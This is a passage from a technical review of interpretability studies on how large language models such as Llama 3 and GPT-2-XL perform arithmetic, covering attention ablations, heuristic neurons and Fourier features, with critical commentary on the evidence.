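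For the same reason, the averaging can't show at which layer information about the operator reaches "=". It changes the numbers but keeps the "+", so even the averaged vector at "=" can contain the information that the task is addition. In the circuit of Nikankin and colleagues, a layer-2 head copies "+", and the averages would preserve that information.

### The same layers in the intact model

A network under such tight restrictions might solve sums differently from the intact model. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore went back to the full model and blocked the last token's attention to the other positions in one layer at a time, again sparing the opening marker. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop in performance on every task, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. Layer 13 also mattered for A − B + C and A − B − C. This is puzzling because the pared-down circuit handles A − B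 − C almost perfectly without transferring operands in layer 13. Mamidanna and colleagues leave the question open.

They also removed heads from layers 15 and 16 of the circuit. Accuracy on A + B + C was still 95.5% after they had removed 59 of the 64 heads in these layers. Three of the remaining five each attend to one operand: head 21 in layer 16 to the first, head 13 in layer 15 to the second, and head 3 in layer 15 to the third. The first two are the heads that Nikankin and colleagues had found by patching on sums of two numbers. The same search in the full model left the same five heads.

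A third group found the same order. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) patched the last token's attention outputs between three-digit sums. They found that in Llama 3 8B, the second operand reaches the last token at layer 15 and the first at layer 16. The layers differ in other models. Both operands begin to arrive at layer 17 in OLMo 2 7B, and they arrive at layer 28 in Gemma 2 9B.

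The order in which the numbers arrive may also explain why accuracy collapses abruptly when the averaging reaches layer 15. The heads in that layer have just copied the second number to the last token, and the averaging erases it there. The number is still available at its own position, but the later layers evidently don't copy it again.

### Where the pared-down circuit works and where it fails

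Mamidanna and colleagues applied the circuit to seven other tasks and to Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the layers they had chosen for A + B + C. In the table, accuracy is that of the full model, and faithfulness is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit preserves.

| Task | Llama-3-8B: accuracy | Llama-3-8B: faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
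| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% | 51.8% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |

The only very low score is for A − B + C in Llama-3-8B, a task the full model mostly gets wrong. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model has no consistent method for it. Multiplication also scores poorly, which fits with its circuit having more heads.

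Oddly, the circuit handles sums of three numbers better than sums of two. The prompt format seems to be responsible, since the circuit's faithfulness on sums of two numbers rises from 85.4% to 100% when the prompt is "The sum of 36 and 59 is " instead of "36+59=". The bare prompt is also the only one that ends in "=" rather than a space, but no experiment tested whether that matters.

The circuit fails almost completely on word problems and code. On prompts like "John has 36 cookies. Jane has 59 cookies. Together they have", faithfulness is 0.5%, and on a Python program that prints a + b it is 0.1%. The full model answers more than 99% of both kinds of prompt correctly. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs additional components to interpret such prompts.

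Word problems may still have a short period of transfer. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) patched 333 pairs of word problems at the position just before the answer and found a sharp peak in the effect of attention at layer 40 of a deeper model. In Llama-3-8B, the transfer for word problems might happen in layers other than 15 and 16. It might also depend on earlier exchanges between positions, such as those that connect a variable's name to its value.

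The pattern is less distinct in the older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, where the averaging has to stop earlier, by about layer 11, and the transfer takes longer. Mamidanna and colleagues settled on layers 9 to 15 for Pythia and 9 to 16 for GPT-J, but the circuit still got wrong more than a third of the additions that the full models get right. The brief transfer is well established for the two Llama models but not for GPT-J, and much of the other evidence about arithmetic comes from GPT-J.

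### Whether partial sums form along the way

On "36 + 59 + 20 = ", Llama-3-8B could add 36 and 59 at the position of "59" and pass on 95. The pared-down circuit can't do this, because that position never receives any information about 36, but it still gets almost every sum of three numbers right. The model therefore doesn't need to compute a partial sum at an earlier position.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They replaced one token's vector at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with an uninformative average. On an arithmetic question, all tokens mattered about equally up to the middle of the network and very little after that. If the model worked through the calculation step by step, the numbers used in later steps should have stayed important into deeper layers.

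*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) tested for a partial result more directly. The problems have two steps, $b = d_1 \pm d_2$ and $a = k \pm b$, and the model has to give $a$ without writing $b$ first. Shalev Merin replaced the entire state at all five positions between the equation for $b$ and the token before the answer, at every layer, with the state from another problem. If those positions carried $b$ separately, the answer should have changed accordingly, but it did in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. The same replacement at an operand's own token changed the answer as predicted in 88–90% of pairs. A related test changed the answer in 8% of pairs, so the model may carry a weak trace of the final answer before writing it.

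These results don't rule out partial sums at the last token. *Memory or Reasoning?* (2025) reports that the final result of some mixed expressions depends on an intermediate result there. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, the logit lens showed intermediate results in layers 16 to 27, and in every case an MLP had raised them to the top rank. The circuit of Mamidanna and colleagues is compatible with this because it leaves the last token's MLPs unchanged after the transfer.

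### When the model stops needing attention

Yan studied sums between 200 and 999 with prompts such as "Calculate: 187+236 = ". Yan first copied residual streams from a source prompt into a target prompt, either at the last token alone or at all the other positions. A copy counted as successful only if the model then gave the source's exact sum. Yan numbers the layers from 1 to 32, so Yan's block 17 is layer 16 in Mamidanna and colleagues' numbering.

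| Copy made after block | Success, last token only | Success, all other positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0% | about 99% |
| 17–32 | 100% | about 0% |

Control over the answer therefore passes to the last token between the outputs of blocks 16 and 17. Results for each layer might show a less abrupt change. If the second operand reaches the last token one layer before the first, then after block 16 neither copying the last token alone nor copying everything else should produce the source's sum. With 236+159 as the source and 321+417 as the target, copying everything except the last token should give 236+417, or 653. Yan's table gives a single figure for blocks 0 to 16, so a mixed result at block 16 would not be visible.

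The second experiment set the output of attention to zero at all positions in every block from a chosen one to the last, and left the MLPs intact. Yan's text and table differ by one block on the result. According to the text, accuracy is essentially unchanged if the ablation starts at block 17 or later. In the table, ablating blocks 17–32 reduces accuracy to about 0%, while ablating blocks 18–32 leaves it at 99.9% or more. The table is more plausible because it implies that block 17 is the last block whose attention is needed, which agrees with the copying experiment and with the transfer in layers 15 and 16. The conversion between the two numberings remains somewhat uncertain, since Yan's appendix counts the layers only up to 31.

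With attention removed from the last 15 blocks, the rest of the calculation has to take place in the last token's MLPs. Mamidanna and colleagues noticed with the logit lens that the output of two heads in layers 26 and 28 consistently favours the right answer, but the ablation shows that these heads are hardly necessary, at least for Yan's sums.

Yan's ablation also removes attention to the opening marker, and Mamidanna and colleagues found that removing this attention severely damages performance. The results probably differ because the two studies removed it in different ways. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head that can't attend to the marker attends to something else and writes the result into the residual stream, whereas a head whose output is set to zero writes nothing.

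### Changing 423 into 453

Yan then used edits to find out how the last token represents the answer after the transfer. For the tens digit 5, one takes the average vector of sums in the 400s with that digit, subtracts the average of the other sums in the 400s, and scales the difference to length one. Call the resulting direction $\hat{u}_{4,5}$. The prompt "Calculate: 187+236 = " has the answer 423, and the edit that should turn it into 453 is

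$$h' = h - \beta\,\hat{u}_{4,2} + \alpha\,\hat{u}_{4,5}$$

The edit subtracts a multiple of the direction for a tens digit of 2 and adds a multiple of the direction for 5. The remaining layers then run as usual. Yan chose the strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a small set of edits and kept them fixed for the rest. An edit succeeds only if the model answers exactly 453.

Directions learned in a different context mostly fail. Those learned from sums in the 700s, such as 723 and 753, usually don't make the intended change to 423, and they fail more often the further apart the old and new digits are. Yan therefore fitted a rotation that maps the whole set of tens-digit directions for one hundreds digit onto the set for another. Edits with the rotated directions worked almost as well as edits with directions learned in the right context. Neither a random rotation nor one fitted for the wrong hundreds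 digit helped.

The directions that represent the sum of the two units digits differ more between contexts with different tens digits in later blocks. Their average cosine similarity across these contexts falls from 0.94 after block 17 to 0.41 after block 28. After rotation, it is at least 0.99 throughout.

The successful edits are weaker evidence for the rotation than they appear, because Yan fitted it to every value of the digit, including the two in the edit. With a similarity of 0.99, the rotated directions are almost the same as those learned directly in the new context, so they were almost certain to work wherever the direct ones did. It is more informative that one rotation can match all the directions at once, which means the digits keep their arrangement relative to one another. A stronger test would fit the rotation on eight digits and edit with the other two. The directions also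 depend somewhat on the wording, since they worked well on two paraphrases of the prompt and much worse on a third.

### A location without an algorithm

The edits show that the last token's vector contains directions that control single digits of the answer, but not how the model computes those digits from 187 and 236. The ablations have the same limit, because Mamidanna and colleagues and Yan both leave the late MLPs intact. The results in this section are consistent with those MLPs using heuristic neurons, rotating periodic codes or running a separate circuit for each digit.

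Any such account of Llama 3 must fit the timing, and the existing ones seem to. Nikankin and colleagues' probes recover the answer from layer 16 onward, and *a geometric calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, places an addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B.

The ablations also show only what the model doesn't need. The full model may well combine 36 and 59 at the position of "59" and then not use the result. Shalev Merin found that, in one set of word problems, every token that was varied left a detectable trace at the last token, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence.

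All the ablation results come from short prompts with one-token answers. Mamidanna and colleagues excluded Qwen and Gemma because these models split numbers into digits, and Yan notes that longer answers could make attention necessary again. Gemma, for example, predicts the second digit of an answer at a new position, which starts with no information about either operand.

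## Neuron experiments: the "bag of heuristics" account

The ablation studies treated the MLPs at the last token as whole units. Nikankin and colleagues analyzed them neuron by neuron, mainly in Llama 3-8B. They found that most of the important neurons follow simple numerical rules, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", and that each neuron slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit its rule. They call such a rule a *heuristic* and the collection a *bag of heuristics*. On their account, the model answers "95" to "36+59=" because the neurons' combined effect raises the logit of 95 more than that of any other number.

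### Finding the neurons that matter

Their probes could recover the answer only from layer 16 on, so they searched the MLPs at the last token in the final 16 layers. They patched one neuron at a time and scored its effect with the formula they had used for whole layers. Only a few neurons in each layer had a large average effect across prompts.

They then kept the highest-ranking neurons in each of these layers and mean-ablated the others, along with every component outside the circuit. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) was enough for high faithfulness. This is partly because mean ablation preserves whatever the arithmetic prompts have in common, so the 200 only have to include the neurons whose activations must change with the numbers in the prompt.

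Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a similar figure for Llama 3-8B after ranking the neurons differently. They shortlisted 2,000 neurons per layer by attribution patching, then re-ranked them by exact patching. For addition and subtraction, roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer gave faithfulness close to that of the full model.

The important neurons differ between operators. For a pair of operators, the neurons important to both make up, on average, 54% of those important to at least one. Since each operator has the same number of important neurons, two operators share about 70% of them. Nikankin and colleagues therefore treat each operator as a separate circuit of 3,200 neurons.

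The first MLP is just as sparse, since about 1% of its neurons are enough for high faithfulness. Its neurons already respond to properties of single numbers. One fires for numbers above 100, another for numbers that end in 8, and a third for numbers near 17 or 170. The later neurons can build their rules from these properties.

### What a neuron responds to and what it writes

Nikankin and colleagues describe each neuron by the prompts that activate it and the answers it promotes. This follows a proposal by Geva and colleagues (2021) that MLP neurons work like entries in a memory, with an input pattern as the key and a fixed output as the value.

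To find the key, they recorded the neuron's activation at the last token for every pair of operands from 0 to 300 and plotted the results as one square map per operator. A neuron that responds to the first operand produces horizontal bands, and one that responds to the sum produces diagonal bands. On subtraction prompts, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is strongly active when the result is between 150 and 180, as in "226−68=", whose answer is 158. To find the value, they applied the logit lens to the neuron's output direction and listed the numbers with the highest logits.

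In a *direct heuristic*, the neuron's activation depends on both operands and its output direction promotes the matching answers. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 fires on additions with results around 250, and the ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259. In an *indirect heuristic*, the activation depends on a single operand, and the output direction often carries information for later layers instead of an answer. Neuron 1463 in layer 17 fires when an operand leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. Nine of the ten tokens it promotes most end in 2, although the sum of two operands with that remainder ends in 4 or 9. Neuron 10226 in layer 16 fires for small operands, but the tokens it promotes most, such as 922, 169 and 322, have no visible connection to them.

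### Matching neurons to rules

Nikankin and colleagues inspected many of these maps by eye and then defined five types of heuristic. The examples in the table come from their appendix.

| Type | Rule | Example in Llama 3-8B | Favourite tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Layer 31, neuron 9208: sum from 250 to 300 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a given remainder | Layer 29, neuron 1647: difference divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
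| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Layer 31, neuron 2919: sum with 6 as its tens digit | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | Layer 30, neuron 8806: subtraction of a number from itself | 0, 000, 006, 002 |
| Multiple results (division only) | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Layer 24, neuron 9306: quotient of 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 446, 770, 7 |

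An algorithm then compares every important neuron with every rule:

1. It takes the neuron's activation map $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is the activation on operands $i$ and $j$.
2. If the rule is a direct heuristic, it builds a second map $L$, in which $L_{ij}$ is the logit that the neuron's output direction gives to the correct answer for $i$ and $j$. It multiplies the two maps entry by entry, which gives the neuron's contribution to the right answer on every prompt.
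3. It lists the prompts that fit the rule and counts them. Call this number $k$.
4. It lists the $k$ prompts with the highest values in the neuron's map.
5. It divides the number of prompts on both lists by $k$. The neuron gets the label if the score is at least 0.6.

A neuron can have several labels. Neuron 9208 also has labels for sums from 240 to 270 and for sums with 5 as the tens digit. Overall, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator received at least one label.

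Nobody knows the true function of any neuron, so the threshold is a compromise. Nikankin and colleagues estimated by hand how many labels were wrong and how many were missing at different thresholds, and chose 0.6 to balance the two. The same score is weaker evidence for a rule that more prompts fit. A neuron that fired at random would score, on average, 0.08 on "the sum is divisible by 13" but 0.5 on "the first operand is even", since half of all prompts fit the second rule. A neuron therefore gets the second label even if only 60% of the prompts in the more active half of its map have an even first operand.

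The multiplication in step 2 can also make a neuron look more selective than it is. $L$ depends only on the answer, so the product can vary with the result even if the neuron's activation does not. The patching step screens out neurons with constant activation, but a neuron whose activation tracks one operand could still be labeled as selective for the result because of its output direction.

Naganna and colleagues applied the same method and threshold to 784 addition neurons in Llama 3-8B that rank highly in three prompt formats (symbols, words and code). They could label 594 of these neurons (76%), and 203 of 332 (61%) in the smaller Llama 3.2-1B. The share of neurons that follow a recognisable rule thus depends on the model and on which neurons are selected. Most labels in Llama 3-8B concerned the result. On prompts written in symbols, 808 labels were for the result's digits, 596 for its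 remainders and 387 for its range, compared with 167 for the range of an operand.

### How weak rules can single out 95

Suppose that four rules fire on "36+59=": the result lies between 90 and 120, it is a multiple of 5, it is odd, and its tens digit is 9. These rules are invented, but each belongs to one of the types above. None of them comes close to identifying the answer. The first fits 31 of the numbers from 0 to 999, the second 200, the third 500 and the fourth 100. If each rule adds the same amount $s$ to the logit of every number that fits it, the totals for some candidates are:

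| Candidate | 90 to 120 | Multiple of 5 | Odd | Tens digit 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4s |
| 90 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3s |
| 97 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3s |
| 105 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3s |
| 195 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3s |
| 100 | yes | yes | no | no | 2s |

Only 95 satisfies all four rules, so it has the highest logit however small $s$ is. Its probability depends strongly on $s$, however. Sixteen numbers satisfy exactly three rules, 148 satisfy two, 483 satisfy one and 352 satisfy none. If only these thousand numbers compete, the probability of 95 is

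$$P(95) = \frac{1}{1 + 16e^{-s} + 148e^{-2s} + 483e^{-3s} + 352e^{-4s}}$$

This is about 2% for $s = 1$ and about 90% for $s = 5$. Ten neurons that follow the same rule and each add 0.5 can reach a total of 5 for that rule, which is one reason a bag of heuristics would need many neurons with overlapping rules.

The example also suggests that removing one rule should cause some errors but not destroy the model's accuracy, because the right answer still ties for first place. Without the "odd" rule, 95 ties with 90. Without the range rule, it ties with 195, 295 and so on up to 995. Removing several of the rules that fit the same prompt should reduce accuracy much more.

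### Knocking out heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues ran both experiments. They first removed one heuristic at a time. For each heuristic, they selected 100 correctly answered prompts that fit it and 100 that didn't, set the activations of all neurons with that label to zero, and tested the model again. For most heuristics, accuracy fell further on the prompts that fit. Accuracy on those prompts fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. The 95% is puzzling, because a model should get 100% on prompts chosen for its correct answers. It equals the accuracy that the study reports for Llama 3-8B on all prompts.

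They give two reasons why accuracy did not fall further. Other heuristics still support the right answer, as in the example, and many neurons follow their rule only loosely and stay inactive on some prompts that fit it.

In the second experiment, they chose the neurons separately for each prompt. For "36+59=", this means listing every rule that 36, 59 or 95 satisfies and silencing the neurons that best match those rules, up to a fixed number. As a control, they silenced the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules the prompt doesn't satisfy. Silencing the matching neurons lowered accuracy much more than the control did in all four models, and the difference was larger in Llama 3-70B than in Pythia and GPT-J.

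The labels therefore predict which prompts a neuron matters for. This is a real test of the classification, but an easy one to pass. A direct heuristic's score depends on the neuron's contribution to the correct answer, so the experiment compares silencing many neurons that push towards 95 with silencing neurons that mostly push towards other numbers. Accuracy would fall in the same way if the neurons were parts of an algorithm that computes 95. A stricter control would silence unlabelled neurons that support 95 just as strongly.

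Both experiments also test whether the neurons are necessary, but neither tests whether the heuristics are sufficient to produce the model's answers. The 200 neurons per layer preserve the model's performance with their actual activations, which vary continuously from prompt to prompt. The heuristics are a simplified description of those activations. One could test this description by replacing each neuron's activation with a fixed "on" or "off" value according to its label and checking whether the model still answers "95". Nikankin and colleagues do not report such a test, so we don't know how much of the model's accuracy the heuristics can reproduce.

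### Why some answers are wrong

Llama 3-8B gets a few percent of additions and 16% of multiplications wrong. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether this happens because too few heuristics apply to a prompt, or because the heuristics that do apply give the right answer too little support. The support could be too weak because the heuristics fail to fire or because their output directions barely promote the right answer.

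"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" compares 50 correctly answered prompts with 50 incorrectly answered ones. The incorrectly answered prompts had more matching heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the explanation that errors come from a lack of heuristics. The paper then multiplies each neuron's activation by the logit its output direction gives to the correct answer, and adds up the products. The total was slightly higher for the correctly answered prompts, so errors seem to come from the neurons adding too little to the correct answer's logit.

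This is modest evidence, since both the difference and the sample are small. The totals also include only the support for the right answer. A model answers "105" to "36+59=" when 105 gets more support than 95, which can happen even if 95 has strong support. The margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong answer would be more informative.

Nikankin and colleagues contrast these errors with the robustness of a genuine algorithm, which in principle works for all numbers. But a network can carry out an algorithm imprecisely. If a model encoded numbers as angles and added the angles with a small error, it would sometimes answer 94 or 96 instead of 95. Errors alone therefore don't distinguish a bag of heuristics from a noisy algorithm. The type of error might, because different mechanisms should lead the model to confuse different numbers.

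### The same neurons during training

A model could learn one method of arithmetic early in training and replace it with another later. Nikankin and colleagues checked whether this happened in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers had published copies of the model from many points in its training. They analysed the final model, at step 143,000, and earlier copies at 10,000-step intervals back to step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance.

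Nikankin and colleagues first checked when each heuristic neuron of the final model acquired its label. Some already had theirs at step 23,000, and the share rose gradually from there. Earlier copies of the model also contained heuristic neurons that the final model lacks. To see how much these mattered, they measured the circuit's faithfulness in each copy twice, once with all its heuristic neurons and once with only those it shares with the final model. On average, the shared neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution, and the role of the others shrank as training went on.

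Finally, they repeated the prompt-by-prompt knockout on every copy, using 50 correctly answered prompts per operator and silencing 5, 10 or 25 matching neurons in each layer. At every stage, silencing the matching neurons reduced accuracy much more than silencing random heuristic neurons, and silencing 25 per layer brought it close to zero.

These results are good evidence that no sudden switch takes place after step 23,000, but they can't show what the model did before then. Pythia-6.9B is also a weak model to draw conclusions from. Even the final version gets most additions and subtractions wrong, so it may lack an algorithm that better models have. Its 75% accuracy on division is less impressive than it looks, because half of the permitted division prompts have the answer 0.

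### From simple neurons to "no algorithm"

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". They use "algorithm" to mean a general procedure, such as the written addition that children learn, and "memorization" to mean storing individual problems with their answers. They place the bag of heuristics, a combination of many memorised rules, between the two. On the project's web page, they add that the training results make another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely".

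The evidence against pure memorisation is strong. The model can't be using one neuron per sum, because there are about 90,000 additions with operands from 0 to 300 and only 3,200 important neurons, most of which respond to large groups of prompts. The evidence that the rules themselves are memorised is weaker, because none of the experiments compares sums that appeared in the training data with sums that did not.

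The case against an algorithm is weaker, because it moves from the behaviour of single neurons to that of the whole collection. The neurons of a network that carries out an algorithm might look just as simple. Take three remainder rules of the kind in the classification:

| | Divided by 4 | Divided by 5 | Divided by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 36 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Remainder of 59 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
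| Remainder of the sum | 3 | 0 | 7 |

Each remainder of the sum follows from the two above it (1 + 4 = 5, which leaves 0 after division by 5). Among the numbers from 0 to 219, only 95 leaves the remainders 3, 0 and 7. A sum of two two-digit numbers is at most 198, so its three remainders identify it exactly. This method applies the Chinese remainder theorem and is a complete algorithm for adding two-digit numbers. Each of its parts is a simple rule, and the parts can work in any order. An unordered collection of heuristics could therefore still be an algorithm.

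Small networks appear to do something of this kind. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one to four layers on modular addition. The neurons mostly learned waves of a single frequency. In one example with modulus 66, a neuron peaks at every sixth number and is active only on those numbers and their immediate neighbours, so it responds to the remainder after division by 6. With modulus 67, which is prime, the groups are only approximate. Such neurons would look like remainder heuristics if examined one at a time. McCracken and colleagues show mathematically that if the frequencies are chosen at random, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. They call the algorithm an approximate Chinese remainder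 theorem.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a second example, a small network whose MLP neurons jointly compute a numerical integral, which is hard to guess from any single neuron. The paper also warns that proving that a model uses one algorithm and not another takes much more validation than giving a plausible description. The warning applies equally to claims that Llama 3 uses an algorithm and to claims that it uses none.

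Neither example shows that a pretrained model uses an algorithm, but other researchers have interpreted similar neurons as parts of more structured mechanisms. Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret neurons in GPT-J as steps of the Clock algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 neurons in Llama 3.1-8B that respond periodically and together compute much of the sum. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons are fragments of circuits for separate digits. In a small qualitative check on Llama 3-8B, they found a neuron for even results among those that distinguish units digits, and one for results from 900 to 999 among those that distinguish hundreds digits. They conclude that heuristic rules and a compositional mechanism "need not be mutually exclusive".

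Nikankin and colleagues' data can't easily settle the matter because of the categories they used. They acknowledge that people chose the heuristic types based on what people can recognise, and would like a method that finds the model's abstractions without this bias. The 9% of neurons without a label showed no clear pattern on inspection, but might follow rules nobody has thought of. The labelled neurons pose a similar problem. If a neuron's activation rises and falls as a smooth wave with period 5, the prompts that activate it most share a remainder, so the algorithm labels it a remainder neuron. The list of types doesn't include waves, so the classification can't provide evidence against an account based on them.

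Some of the findings favour a bag of heuristics over a tidy algorithm. No standard method of subtraction needs a special neuron for identical operands, and no standard method of division needs one that promotes 1, 2, 7 and 8 together. The neurons also follow their rules unevenly, and the rules for ranges, digits and remainders overlap in ways that a designed procedure would avoid. But a model could combine a regular algorithm with many irregular additions like these. The knockout results would look much the same, because the knockouts group neurons by label and don't test whether neurons with different labels depend on one another.

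The conclusion may also not hold for models with single-digit tokens, as Nikankin and colleagues warn, because written addition requires access to separate digits. Baeumel and colleagues found one relevant difference in Gemma 2 9B, where no neurons passed their test for sensitivity to the units digits when the model was predicting the hundreds digit. A rule such as "the result ends in 5" would not help it predict that digit, so a bag of heuristics in Gemma would at least need different heuristics for each digit it writes.

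Nikankin and colleagues argue that if models lack an arithmetic algorithm, improving their arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture, not just adjustments to a finished model. Their accuracy figures make this less certain. Llama 3-70B has the same basic design as Llama 3-8B, and they describe both as using a bag of heuristics, yet the larger model gets 99% of the multiplications right, compared with 84% for the smaller one. On division, however, the larger model gets only 73% right, compared with 92% for the smaller one.

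## Fitting periodic functions: Fourier features and the Clock account

No rule on Nikankin and colleagues' list describes a wave, so they could not have found waves among their neurons. Two other groups treated a model's internal values as functions of the numbers in the prompt, split those functions into waves of different lengths, and tested whether the model's arithmetic depends on them. Their basic unit is the *Fourier feature*, a pair of directions that encode a number $n$ as $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$ for some period $T$. With a period of 10, all numbers that end in 5 have the same code. With a period of 100, 95 has almost the same code as 94 and exactly the same code as 195.

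### Long and short waves in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 48-layer GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, worded in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93." The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of held-out sums correctly. Baeumel and colleagues found that GPT-2-XL gets nearly all additions wrong without fine-tuning, so the results describe a method that the model acquired, or at least completed, during fine-tuning.

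Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens and found that the top prediction in layers 20 to 30 was rarely right but often within 10 of the answer. They then applied it to the output of each attention layer and each MLP separately, which gives one logit for every number from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers. Attention in layer 40 raised the logits of numbers that leave the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and by 10. Most MLPs also raised the logits of numbers close to 108.

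A *Fourier transform* splits such a list of logits into waves and gives the strength of each. Here wave $k$ completes $k$ cycles over the range, so its period is $520/k$. Across the test set, waves with short periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out in the last 15 layers. The MLPs also produced strong waves with long periods, but the attention layers did not.

The two kinds of wave complement each other. A wave with period 520 that peaks at 108 is almost as high at 107 (99.99% of the peak), so it locates the answer roughly but can't separate neighbouring numbers. A wave with period 2 separates 108 from 107 completely, but not from 106. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves in the final logits add up to a curve that peaks at 108.

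To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered the layers' outputs. They replaced each output vector with the closest vector whose effect on the number logits contains none of the unwanted waves. They counted periods of up to 10.4 as short and all others as long.

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
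| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors match the division of labour. Removing the long waves from the MLPs made answers wrong by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Removing the short waves from attention made answers wrong by less than 6. There are about four times as many short waves as long ones, yet removing the short ones from the MLPs lowered accuracy by less than two points, so the number of waves removed doesn't by itself explain the damage.

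Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly works out its remainder after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10. The evidence for the claim about attention is weaker. Removing the short waves from both kinds of layer did far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the MLPs must supply part of the remainder too. In addition, the filter removes only the waves that a layer's output would produce in the logits. An MLP could compute the last digit and pass it to later attention layers in directions the filter doesn't affect, and attention would then only write it out.

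### Where the periods come from

GPT-2-XL doesn't have to learn these periods from the addition problems. Zhou and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in its *number embeddings*, the vectors it looks up for number tokens before the first layer. When they trained the same architecture from random weights on addition alone, the peaks did not appear. That model reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were never larger than 2.

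The embeddings had a much larger effect in GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers. It reached 54% accuracy when trained from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues gave it fixed pretrained embeddings and trained the other layers from scratch, it reached 100% with all five random seeds. Pretrained number embeddings clearly help with learning addition, but they differ from random ones in many ways, including how well they encode size. Training with pretrained embeddings after filtering out the short periods would show how much of the benefit comes from those periods.

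Peaks in a spectrum are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the earlier study, found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined. These included large transformers, language models with other architectures, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that assign each word a fixed vector. The peaks appear even in simple counts of how often each number occurs in a body of text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

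A peak at period 10 therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can tell last digits apart. Fu and colleagues prove this with a code that places each number on a line:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

The first term depends on the last digit and the second on the digits before it. With $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, 36 is at 30.09, 46 at 30.12 and 37 at 35.09, so numbers with the same last digit form tight groups. With $B = 31$, they are at 123, 154 and 128, and the groups are mixed together. The peak at period 10 is equally strong in both cases. But on the numbers from 0 to 999, a linear classifier can identify the last digit almost perfectly in the first case and at most 10.9% of the time in the second.

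Trained networks can also have a strong Fourier peak without remainders that a linear probe can read. Fu and colleagues trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, then tested linear probes for remainders on the number embeddings. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect classification. The transformer scored 96 for odd versus even and 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger peak at period 10 but scored no better than chance. Its embeddings varied so much in other ways that those of numbers with different last digits overlapped. Adding *residual connections*, which carry each layer's input forward to its output, raised the LSTM's scores to 85 for odd versus even and 39 for the last digit.

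Fu and colleagues then changed the training text to find out where readable remainders come from:

| Change to the training text | Probe score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Numbers replaced with sequences from other texts | 28.8 |
| Every number drawn at random by overall frequency | chance |

The peaks remained after every change. A transformer therefore learns to tell last digits apart by using the words around a number and other numbers nearby, while the peaks require only the frequencies with which numbers appear.

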